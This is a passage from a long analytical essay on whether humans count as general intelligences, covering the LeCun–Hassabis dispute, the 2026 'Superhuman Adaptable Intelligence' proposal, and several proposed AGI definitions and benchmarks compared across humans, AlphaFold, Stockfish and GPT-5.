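LeCun assumed that the brain has 10^14 synapses (connections between nerve cells) and that 32 bits are enough to describe each one. The whole brain then takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits to describe. Two brains with the same description would do the same thing, so brains can sort pictures into yes and no in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different ways.

Suppose, for example, that the eye has three fibres and the brain has five switches. The switches have 2^5, or 32, settings, so this brain can perform at most 32 of the 256 tasks, or one in eight. To be able to perform all 256, it would need eight switches, one for each picture.

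A real brain would likewise need one bit for each picture its eye could send, which is 2^1,000,000 bits. That number has 301,030 digits, while the number of bits in LeCun's estimate has 16. The share of tasks the brain can perform is so small that it makes no difference whether the estimate of 32 bits is right, or whether the brain also stores information in other ways. Multiplying LeCun's estimate by a trillion would give a number with only 28 digits.

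The slip in 2019 therefore mattered, because the argument works only with the corrected count. If there were only 2^1,000,000 tasks, a brain would need just a million bits to have a different setting for each, and by LeCun's own estimate it has three billion times as many.

With the corrected count, though, the argument would rule out general intelligence in any physical system. A system with as many bits as LeCun allows the brain could cover every task for an eye with 51 fibres, but not for one with 52, because each extra fibre doubles the number of pictures. A computer that stored one bit in each of the observable universe's roughly 10^80 atoms could cover every task for an eye with only 265 fibres, far short of a million.

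So the count shows that people don't have universal intelligence, but Hassabis had not claimed that they do. It can't show that people are narrow compared with some other possible mind. It is also a poor way to rank minds, because it measures only how much a system can store. A petabyte of computer storage holds more than twice as many bits as LeCun's estimate for the brain, but nobody would call it a more general intelligence.

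The tasks that people cannot do are also mostly worthless, because nearly all of them are noise, as are nearly all the rules that the No Free Lunch theorem averages over. LeCun accepts that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity. He adds that what counts as simple depends on the measure, and so perhaps on the mind. If so, other minds might find order where people see noise.

Any language a mind uses to describe tasks has only a limited number of short descriptions. Ten bits can name at most 1,024 tasks, and 20 bits about a million. A mind built very differently from ours might find a different set of tasks simple, but that set would be just as tiny a share of the total, so most of what people can't comprehend would be incomprehensible to it too.

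To show that people are narrow, LeCun would need tasks with a pattern that some real system can learn but people can't. Protein structure prediction is such a task if people have to work unaided, which makes it better evidence for his view than the count. But it is only one task, and nobody has drawn a fair sample of tasks with learnable patterns and measured the share that people can manage.

### What the Turing machine leaves out

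Hassabis's argument has the opposite fault, because almost any computer would pass his test. A cheap laptop is an approximate Turing machine, and so are some much simpler systems.

In an elementary cellular automaton, each cell in a row is either on or off, and its next state depends only on its present state and the states of its two neighbours. Those are three bits, so there are 256 possible rules, the same number as before. Matthew Cook proved that just one of these rules, Rule 110, is universal, meaning that a row applying it over and over can carry out any computation if the row is long enough and starts in the right pattern.

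The row of cells doesn't learn anything, since somebody has to supply the right starting pattern, which is the program. Turing's proof that one machine can run every program doesn't show that a machine can discover which program a problem calls for. Hassabis wrote that a general system can *learn* anything computable, which is a much stronger claim, and Turing-completeness isn't enough to support it.

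Assuming unlimited time and memory also means that the word "general" no longer tells us what a person can do in a lifetime. A person with a pencil could simulate a small protein folding, but it would take about a billion years. If that counts as an ability, people can already predict protein structures unaided. LeCun seems right to insist on limited resources here.

Chess, science and the 747 are better evidence for Hassabis's view. None of them resembles what human ancestors had to do, and people worked out how to create them rather than following a program someone else had supplied. An aeroplane is the work of thousands of people who use computers and build on what several generations of engineers learned, so it is better evidence that people are general together than that one brain is. But each of those engineers had to learn a subject that did not exist a few centuries ago, and most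 of them could have learned a different one.

By this stage the two men disagreed less about facts than their tone suggested. Both accept that every finite system specialises and that people have learned a very wide range of things. LeCun told Manyika that there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day match people in every domain, and that he objects to the word "general". Hassabis uses the word to mean an ability to learn in principle, while LeCun denies that it applies to anything with a limited brain and lifetime.

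### The 2026 paper

In February 2026 LeCun made the case at greater length with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. Goldfeder and colleagues defend five positions:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.
2. An intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.
3. Neither companies nor universities agree on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions of AGI are not good enough.
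5. Researchers should aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead.

Only the first claim is about people, and the next two would still hold if it were false. The second also makes the first less important, because people lose little by lacking generality if an intelligence can be useful without it.

They support the first position with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while things people find hard, such as chess, are easier for computers. They explain that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive. This explanation is plausible, but the paradox shows only that people and computers have different strengths, as any two systems would unless both were universal. If it proved that people are narrow, it would also prove that computers are.

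Their other examples are Carlsen's chess and echolocation. They say that humans can't echolocate at a high level, which is certainly true compared with bats. But some blind people click their tongues and use the echoes to locate walls, doorways and parked cars. They learned this with ears that evolved for other purposes, and most people never try it. Echolocation therefore shows a limit on how well people can learn an unusual skill, as Carlsen's chess does, but it also shows that people can learn a wider range of skills than everyday life suggests.

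They reply to Hassabis that people lack both kinds of intelligence he distinguished. Even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, which they consider far from obvious, people have finite time, memory and attention, and so can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". This repeats the counting argument without the numbers and has the same weakness.

### Verdicts on other definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues judge definitions of AGI by three criteria. The goal must be feasible, researchers must be able to measure progress towards it, and the definition must be consistent, so that anything that meets it is general.

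They argue that most of the definitions they consider fail the test of consistency. One requires the versatility of a well-educated adult, and they object that an adult isn't general. Hassabis's definition, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", fails because it is limited to what humans can do and also leaves out physical tasks. Chollet's fails because he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which they call a contradiction in terms. Legg and Hutter's fails the test of feasibility, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment.

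The verdict on Legg and Hutter's formula seems mistaken. The formula is a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. An agent could also score highly while failing in almost all environments. The formula's weakness is that nobody can compute the score.

Their table lists OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", twice. In one row they credit it to OpenAI and reject it because nobody could measure it. In another they credit the same words to a 2024 paper by other researchers and reject them as inconsistent. They note that some definitions fail for more than one reason, so the two verdicts are compatible, but the double entry suggests that the table is rough.

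A larger problem is that no definition of general intelligence could pass the first two tests together. The goal isn't feasible if "general" means everything computable, and Goldfeder and colleagues say a definition isn't really general if it means anything less. The definitions fail because of how they interpret the word, and a reader who takes "general" to mean "able to learn many kinds of task" has no reason to accept most of the verdicts. That reader's interpretation is closer to ordinary English, in which a hospital can be called general without treating every possible illness.

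They anticipate the objection that this is only a dispute about words, and reply that words matter a great deal when they name a field's goal. If researchers believe that people are general, they may aim to copy people and neglect useful things that people can't do. The worry is reasonable, and protein structure prediction is a good example of something such a field might have neglected. But DeepMind built AlphaFold even though its chief executive thinks that people are general.

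### Folding proteins and folding laundry

AlphaFold is the paper's main evidence that specialised AI systems perform better. DeepMind designed it for one task and trained it on data for that task, and it far outperformed earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry.

They argue that a system has limited capacity, so any capacity it uses for laundry is unavailable for proteins. They compare this to ecology, where an animal that can live in many places is rarely the best adapted to any one of them. They also cite "negative transfer" in machine learning, in which training one network on two tasks makes it worse at one or both, because the changes that help with the first task undo what it learned for the second.

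Negative transfer does happen, but training on several tasks can also help when the tasks have something in common, as they acknowledge. LeCun himself hopes for more of this in science. He told Manyika that the models that work well for proteins today are "really specialized", but that researchers might train a generic model on data from many sources and then adjust it for a particular experiment. The early training would help where data was scarce. So the best system for a new problem may be one that has already learned about many others.

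Goldfeder and colleagues also allow an exception that weakens much of their conclusion. They expect a general system to lose to a protein specialist unless it contains specialised parts and sends each problem to the right one. Some large language models already work roughly like this, passing each piece of text through only some of their parts. A household robot that contained a copy of AlphaFold, or could reach it over the internet, could predict protein structures as well as fold laundry. Its general ability would come from specialised parts, which is also how they describe the brain, as "a system of systems".

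Even if specialists always outperform generalists, it doesn't follow that people are specialists. AlphaFold's success shows that one machine does better than people at one task. Showing that people can learn only a narrow range of tasks would require different evidence.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues define an SAI as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They propose to measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They think the most promising route is to let systems learn from unlabelled data, such as video, and build models of the world for planning.

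The definition has some advantages over those it is meant to replace. It treats human ability as a level to surpass, so a machine that predicted protein structures would get credit for doing what no person can. It also rewards learning, which avoids the problem Chollet raised, that a designer can build in any amount of skill in advance. Its proponents say it is closest to Chollet's definition, except that they refuse to call it general and reject his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence.

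But they leave open what makes a task useful, saying it could be economic value or social agreement. They regard the choice as largely beside the point, but it matters to anyone who wants to measure an SAI, because the number of possible tasks is unlimited and a researcher has to choose which ones to time. By their own third test, the definition is incomplete until someone makes that choice. Protein structure prediction would surely be on any list now, but it might not have been on a list based on economic value in 1958, when Kendrew's plasticine model of myoglobin had no commercial use.

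"Speed" is also unclear, because who learns faster depends on what is counted. In Dubey and colleagues' small video game, people needed far fewer actions to learn than the program did. But a computer can act very quickly, so the program might have learned in fewer hours. A researcher could also count the energy used or the number of examples.

AlphaFold, the paper's best example of a useful machine, has little of the adaptability that the paper recommends, so it would do badly as an SAI. Once trained, it predicts structures and does not go on to learn other tasks, such as chess or plumbing. The DeepMind researchers who built it did the adapting, and they have a lot of this quality. Several had worked on quite different problems before they turned to proteins.

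### Generality under another name

Goldfeder and colleagues' formal measure covers only the speed of learning, although their introduction includes the range of tasks a system can learn as well as the time it takes. Speed alone can't be what they want. Suppose one system can learn ten kinds of task in an hour each, and another can learn a thousand kinds in two hours each. The first learns twice as fast, but the second is plainly closer to an intelligence that can exceed humans at anything they do.

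If the range of tasks a system can learn counts, SAI is very close to general intelligence in the sense of an ability to learn many kinds of task. It also requires superhuman results and excludes useless tasks, but a system that met the definition would have to learn at least as broadly as humanity as a whole. A commenter under the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* makes a similar objection to LeCun's earlier statements. LeCun says that there is no such thing as AGI, but also that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. The commenter points out that most people would call such machines AGI.

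LeCun has since moved even closer to this idea of generality. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that in May 2026 he suggested real intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training, rather than in knowledge or skills already learned. This standard favours breadth, because a system that can do this for only one kind of problem is little use for other kinds. People also do fairly well by it. Perutz, for example, found the missing phases of a protein crystal without being trained to do so, since nobody yet knew how.

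Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that an SAI needn't be one system. They reject a single model or architecture for everything, and would accept a collection of specialists that engineers connect as needed. The collection as a whole would then have the breadth, but something would still have to recognise a new problem, choose a specialist, and notice when none was suitable. At present people do much of that work. A machine that took it over would need to be general in the same way as the people it replaced, even if it couldn't predict a protein's structure or fold a shirt itself.

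Goldfeder and colleagues' point about finite energy and infinitely many tasks doesn't rule out such a machine, because a learner doesn't have to prepare for every task in advance. A student who could become either a surgeon or a plumber puts no energy into learning plumbing after choosing medicine. Being able to learn any one of many tasks takes much less energy than learning all of them, and SAI depends on this difference as much as AGI does.

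## Humans as the standard for AGI, 2023 to 2026

Most researchers who define AGI still measure it against people, and Shane Legg now does too. The formula for universal intelligence that he published with Marcus Hutter in 2007 doesn't mention people, but in 2023 he and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that rates AI systems by how many people they outperform.

### Levels set by percentiles

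Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate a system on performance (how well it does a task) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance). Generality is either narrow or general, while performance has five levels for AI systems. An Emerging system does as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A Competent one reaches the median of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th percentile and an Exceptional one the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everybody. A Competent AGI must reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, and AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow.

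Morris and colleagues' percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill being tested, so a test of written English leaves out people who can't read it. This method works poorly for protein structure prediction, because nobody can compute a structure mentally and so there is no group of skilled people to take a percentile of. Morris and colleagues say that AlphaFold does better than the world's top scientists, but those scientists use computers, so AlphaFold is being compared with people aided by machines.

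Read literally, the scale also gives people a low grade. Suppose there are 100 cognitive tasks, such as chess, bookkeeping and reading Korean, and an adult has learned to do 40 of them as well as the typical skilled person. That adult falls below the median on the other 60 and so isn't Competent. The nearest grade is Emerging, the same as ChatGPT in 2023. Morris and colleagues don't intend this, because they write that individual humans "lack consistent performance across all possible tasks, but are generally intelligent". They also require a general system to learn new skills, which people do well. But an ordinary adult's grade depends on which tasks are on the list and how many a system must pass, and they leave both open.

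On the scale proposed by Morris and colleagues, tasks that people can't do count only at the top level, a superhuman general system that they call artificial superintelligence. Such a system might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. To show that a system isn't an AGI, a tester looks for things that people can typically do and the system can't, and has no reason to look for things that the system can do and people can't.

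*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to dividing AI into narrow and general, and proposed five levels of generality instead. More levels would distinguish a program that does one task from one that does fifty, but they wouldn't settle which tasks to count.

### Ten abilities and three modalities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills. Its tests are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of correlations like Spearman's. They cover ten abilities worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks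 for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

The tests cover text, images (including video) and sound. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and the control of a body because they want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". None of their ten abilities involves smell, taste or temperature either.

This assumes that a mind can be separated from the organs that supply its data. If so, people's inability to perceive atomic positions in a protein is a limit of their sensors and doesn't count against their minds. But Hendrycks and colleagues apply the principle unevenly. Eyes are sensors too, and the vision tests measure how well a system interprets a picture, whatever the quality of its camera. Researchers could test touch in the same way, as Bach-y-Rita's group did when blind people told a cup from a telephone through the skin of their backs. Cattell-Horn-Carroll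 theory also has tentative categories for touch and smell. So the choice of what to test also assumes that sight, sound and text are the modalities that matter, perhaps because current AI models take them in.

Vision and hearing carry 20% of the marks, so a person who can neither see nor hear could score no more than about 80%. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, but she took a degree at Radcliffe College in 1904 and wrote a dozen books. She was a well-educated adult, and nobody would conclude from such a score that she was only partly a general intelligence.

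Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg also co-wrote, is more careful about this. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, including perception, learning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition. They say that a system may not need every modality to behave intelligently, though each extra one probably helps. They leave out touch, smell and temperature for now because nobody knows how much these contribute. They also note that AI systems have modalities that people lack. A language model takes in text directly, while a person has to read it by sight or touch, and some systems perceive their surroundings by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. They leave the question of how to count such abilities to later versions.

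One proposal is to give AI systems the same tests as a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and to report each system's percentile on ten faculties. Under this proposal, a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. Most people would fall below the median on at least one. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. The share is higher in practice because people who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, only one person in 11 would pass. The median on every faculty is still a sensible target for a machine that has to stand in for anybody.

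### The claim that AGI has arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist who think that machines have already met the human standard. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They treat people as paradigm examples of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as clearly lacking it, however good it is at sums.

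Chen and colleagues spend much of their argument rejecting proposed requirements for general intelligence. They say it needn't be perfect or universal, needn't work as a human brain does and needn't exceed people. No individual can do every cognitive task, and other species have abilities that people lack. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and many insects see light that is invisible to humans, but Chen and colleagues don't think this counts against human general intelligence. The same reasoning would apply to people's inability to perceive protein structure. The insect example covers the sensory limit, and the point that no individual can do everything covers the processing limit.

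Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where Chen and three colleagues worked on the comment, describes their evidence as three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the university found that people in a Turing test judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and Chen and colleagues say the best models had reached this tier too. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require for general intelligence because hardly any people achieve it.

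Chen and colleagues assume that people are general intelligences without arguing for it. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, identified this assumption as the important step. Chen and colleagues mention the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans, call it coherent and interesting, and set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". Setting it aside is reasonable in a short article, but that description was already out of date, because LeCun and Hassabis had publicly argued about a version of the view less than two months earlier.

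The comment is not evidence that humans are general intelligences, because its conclusion is conditional. Chen's own summary is that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." LeCun could accept that sentence and still hold that neither humans nor LLMs have general intelligence.

### Replies to Chen and colleagues

In the same discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story found the comment inconsistent about people. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do. But when critics object that language models have no bodies, and so can't do the many human tasks that involve moving about, they accuse the critics of anthropocentric bias. They give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose intelligence did not depend on being able to move. Hawking is a good reason to think that movement isn't essential to intelligence. But if some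 human tasks can be excluded because they aren't essential, the standard is no longer simply what people can do, and someone has to explain why conversation and algebra should still count.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected to relying on behaviour at all. A big enough table, with a suitable reply to every possible typed message, would pass any test conducted by keyboard, and nobody would call it intelligent. Tables of this kind score very differently under Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's. Such a table couldn't exist in practice, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 5 × 10^147 messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A real machine that answers well must therefore be doing something cleverer than looking up answers.

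Maudlin knows this and says that size doesn't matter because the point is about concepts. He seems right that intelligence isn't the same thing as behaviour, but Chen and colleagues use behaviour as evidence, and evidence can be strong without being proof. His more relevant point is that a shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that many people are making convincing fakes. Since companies train language models to produce human-like text, such text is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model.

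In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, when only people are black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, and the concept of intelligence comes from people. Engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without attributing intelligence to them.

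Knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain why it solves one problem and fails at another, just as knowing that neurons fire doesn't explain a chess player's success. Leon Bergen, one of the comment's four authors, says of such systems that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's argument also has the strange implication that if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, there would be the same reason to stop crediting humans with intelligence. Vannacci could answer that humans are intelligent whatever the explanation, because the word was made for them. But that would make people general by definition, as Newell and Simon did, without showing how wide people's range is.

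The most damaging reply challenges the inference from test scores to broad ability. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of another reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that benchmarks mostly measure separate skills in controlled conditions. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen, though nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason abstractly about people. They also describe a comparison in which language models and people judged how reliable news sources were. The verdicts often agreed, but only the people became less confident when the evidence was thin.

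Quattrociocchi and colleagues also play down AI's proofs of open problems in mathematics as quick recombinations of known techniques. This point is weaker, because much human mathematics also recombines known techniques.

Other critics objected to the question itself. One reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) compared "human intelligence" with "game", Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a word that people use easily even though the things it covers share no single feature. *Turing cycles*, a post on a philosopher's blog, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another.

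### Many dimensions and no scale

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) turns this complaint into a theory. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and this capacity is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. The definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they combined all the environments into one number, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel think can only be done arbitrarily. One formula might give a system a general intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible one would give a very different number.

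The human standard has been called "arguably unprincipled". Apes presumably have some general intelligence too, so one could ask why they aren't the standard. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they are helpless in the deep sea or in midair. People will look general on a test of what they happen to be good at, but they could fail one based on what dolphins are good at.

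Yet Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They can say this even if every weighting of tasks is arbitrary, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task. A person scores 50 on 60 of them, including chess, and zero on the others. A chess engine scores 100 on chess and zero on everything else. With equal weights, the person averages 30 and the engine 1. If the other 99 tasks shared the remaining weight equally, chess would need more than 37% of the total for the engine to score higher, and nobody would defend that weighting.

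An AI model might also score 50 on 60 tasks, 50 of which are the same as the person's. Each can then do ten tasks that the other can't. Which of them is more general depends entirely on which ten tasks carry more weight, and reasonable people could disagree about that. So even if a person is clearly more general than a chess engine, there may be no clear answer when the comparison is with a leading AI model.

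Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", and their best evidence that the two perceive different things comes from image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people notice no change, but a program that had recognised the object now misidentifies it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that these errors, which critics had taken as proof that the programs understood nothing, came from consistent responses to real features of the images that people can't see. These features are a better example of order that escapes human perception than LeCun's gas, because researchers have found them in ordinary photographs.

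Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre mistake doesn't show that an AI system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. The same reasoning applies to people's inability to perceive protein structure. A failure that looks ridiculous to a mind with a sense for amino-acid sequences would be a blind spot, and every mind has some. However, no one can use the theory to determine when a machine has become an AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this and would drop the term.

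### Denials that have nothing to do with the senses

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "a human being is not an AGI". His position resembles LeCun's, but he gave a different reason. He said that people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, which they make up for by continuing to learn. He didn't mention perception or blind spots.

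In Sutskever's account, the term AGI misled the field. People began to speak of general AI in reaction to programs that could beat Kasparov at chess and do nothing else. Then companies found that training a model on more text made it better at nearly everything, and AGI came to suggest a finished mind that can already do every job, which a person is not. Sutskever would rather build something like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. So he denies that people are general in what they can already do but takes their breadth of learning as the model to copy, and Hassabis could agree with all of this.

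Psychologists use "general" in yet another way. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that in psychology general intelligence refers to correlations between abilities, whatever their number. Krakauer took the scores of 39 AI models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025 and looked for a general factor like Spearman's. The method finds the one weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. If four benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, that total captures a share of

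(1 + 3r) / 4

so it captures everything when r is 1 and a quarter when r is 0.

Krakauer compared models from the same period on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. From March 2023 to March 2024, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.90 and the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation, far more than the 40% to 60% that Krakauer gives as typical for people. That share fell to 80% in the middle of 2024. After September 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering, the share was 64% and the average correlation was 0.43. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that the models had begun to specialise, some in long chains of reasoning and others in broad recall.

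The decline is far from certain because the last period contains only four models. Scores from four models can vary along at most three independent dimensions, so even if the scores are unrelated, the largest dimension must account for at least a third of the variation and will usually account for much more. Krakauer says that the data can't confirm the split. The high figure for 2023 also doesn't mean that AI models were more general than people. Companies were making each new model bigger, which raised all the scores together, and a general factor doesn't measure the range of abilities, as the results for mice showed.

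### Three uses of the human benchmark

Whether human limits undermine the benchmark depends on what the benchmark is for. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, says that humanity is the only instance of general intelligence available for study and warns against treating this one example as a definition. Researchers use people as a standard in at least three ways, and people's inability to perceive protein structure affects these uses differently.

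People can serve as an example of general intelligence, and Chen and colleagues use them this way when they call them paradigm cases. If people are general, then general intelligence is possible, and any system with at least their range has it too. Unless "general" means "able to do everything", people can be a good example without being able to perceive protein structure, just as an elephant is a good example of a large animal even though whales are larger.

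Human performance can also serve as a minimum, so that a system counts as an AGI once it matches people on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues' Competent level is one example. People's inability to predict protein structure doesn't lower this minimum, because nobody counted that among the things people do. But it may be wrong to conclude that a system below the minimum isn't general. Suppose a machine could learn to handle protein sequences, radar echoes, magnetic fields and 500 other kinds of data that mean nothing to an unaided person, but could never follow a conversation. It would fall below the minimum and might still have a wider range than people do. AlphaFold isn't that machine, because it does one thing, but proteins give some reason to take the possibility seriously. Until somebody builds such a machine, the minimum remains useful in practice for telling people when a system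 can do what they do.

The protein case undermines the human range as a standard only when that range is used as the definition of generality or as the upper limit for any mind. If two machines both match a well-educated adult at everything, and one can also work out protein structures from sequences, that one is more general. This conclusion doesn't require weighing one task against another, because the more general machine does everything the other does and something more. Both machines would score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, so that score can't be the upper limit of generality.

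They don't say that human ability is the upper limit of general intelligence. They describe their subject as human-level AI, and Chen and colleagues likewise separate general intelligence from superintelligence. Hardly anyone seems to defend the human limit outright. Writers tend to assume it without noticing when they go from saying that a system matches people to saying that it is fully general. Goldfeder and colleagues were right to object to that step, but their charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to a definition that uses people only as an example or a minimum. Their argument also refutes only a limit set by what one person can do alone. It doesn't refute DragonGod's claim that nothing has a wider range than human civilisation, since civilisation built AlphaFold.

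### Four cases compared

The table applies the definitions to an ordinary adult without tools, AlphaFold 2, Stockfish and GPT-5. GPT-5 stands in for the leading AI models because Hendrycks and colleagues published its score for each ability. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models would presumably do better. Morris and colleagues gave their own ratings for AlphaFold and Stockfish. Most of the other entries are inferences from what each definition requires. The table omits Krakauer's general factor because it describes a group of systems and can't be applied to a single system.

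| Standard | Ordinary adult | AlphaFold 2 | Stockfish | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | General; only Emerging if read literally | Superhuman, narrow | Superhuman, narrow | General, at least Emerging |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High, but under 100% without a good education | About 0% | About 0% | 57% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Near the median overall, below it on some faculties | Fails nearly every faculty | Fails nearly every faculty | Probably strong in problem solving, weak in memory |
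| Chen and colleagues | General, by assumption | Not general | Not general | General |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Broad, with blind spots | Very narrow | Very narrow | Broad, with different blind spots |
| Sutskever's sense of AGI | No, for lack of knowledge | No | No | Closer than a person, but no |

The entries for GPT-5 are based mainly on Hendrycks and colleagues' scores. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which also counts against it under several of the other standards. Morris and colleagues require a general system to learn new skills, Burnell and colleagues list learning and memory as separate faculties, and Sutskever thinks people make up for what they don't know by continuing to learn. GPT-5 also got only 4 of the 10 points for retrieving memories, where Hendrycks and colleagues count making things up as a failure. Chen and colleagues are more forgiving of such errors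 because people have false memories too.

Every standard groups AlphaFold 2 with the chess engine. Being the best in the world at protein structure does almost nothing to make a system general. The adult's result varies between standards, but never because of proteins. The adult loses marks for leaving school early, being below average at something, or not knowing enough. Morris and colleagues consider abilities that no human has only at the very top of their scale, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat lacking such abilities as normal.

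The adult's column would also change if the adult had tools. An AI model can run AlphaFold just as a biochemist can, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools. They admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, so they propose giving the people in the comparison the same tools. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest comparing driverless cars with drivers who have modern safety aids, because that is how people now drive.

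University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* calls people's collective capacity the foundation of human intelligence, not an optional extra. If that is right, testing an adult alone with a pencil is an unusual way to measure human intelligence. But if the adult has a laptop with AlphaFold, the test reveals little about the adult. Both the person and the AI model can then produce a protein's structure in minutes, so the test can only compare how well they choose which protein to ask about and detect wrong answers.
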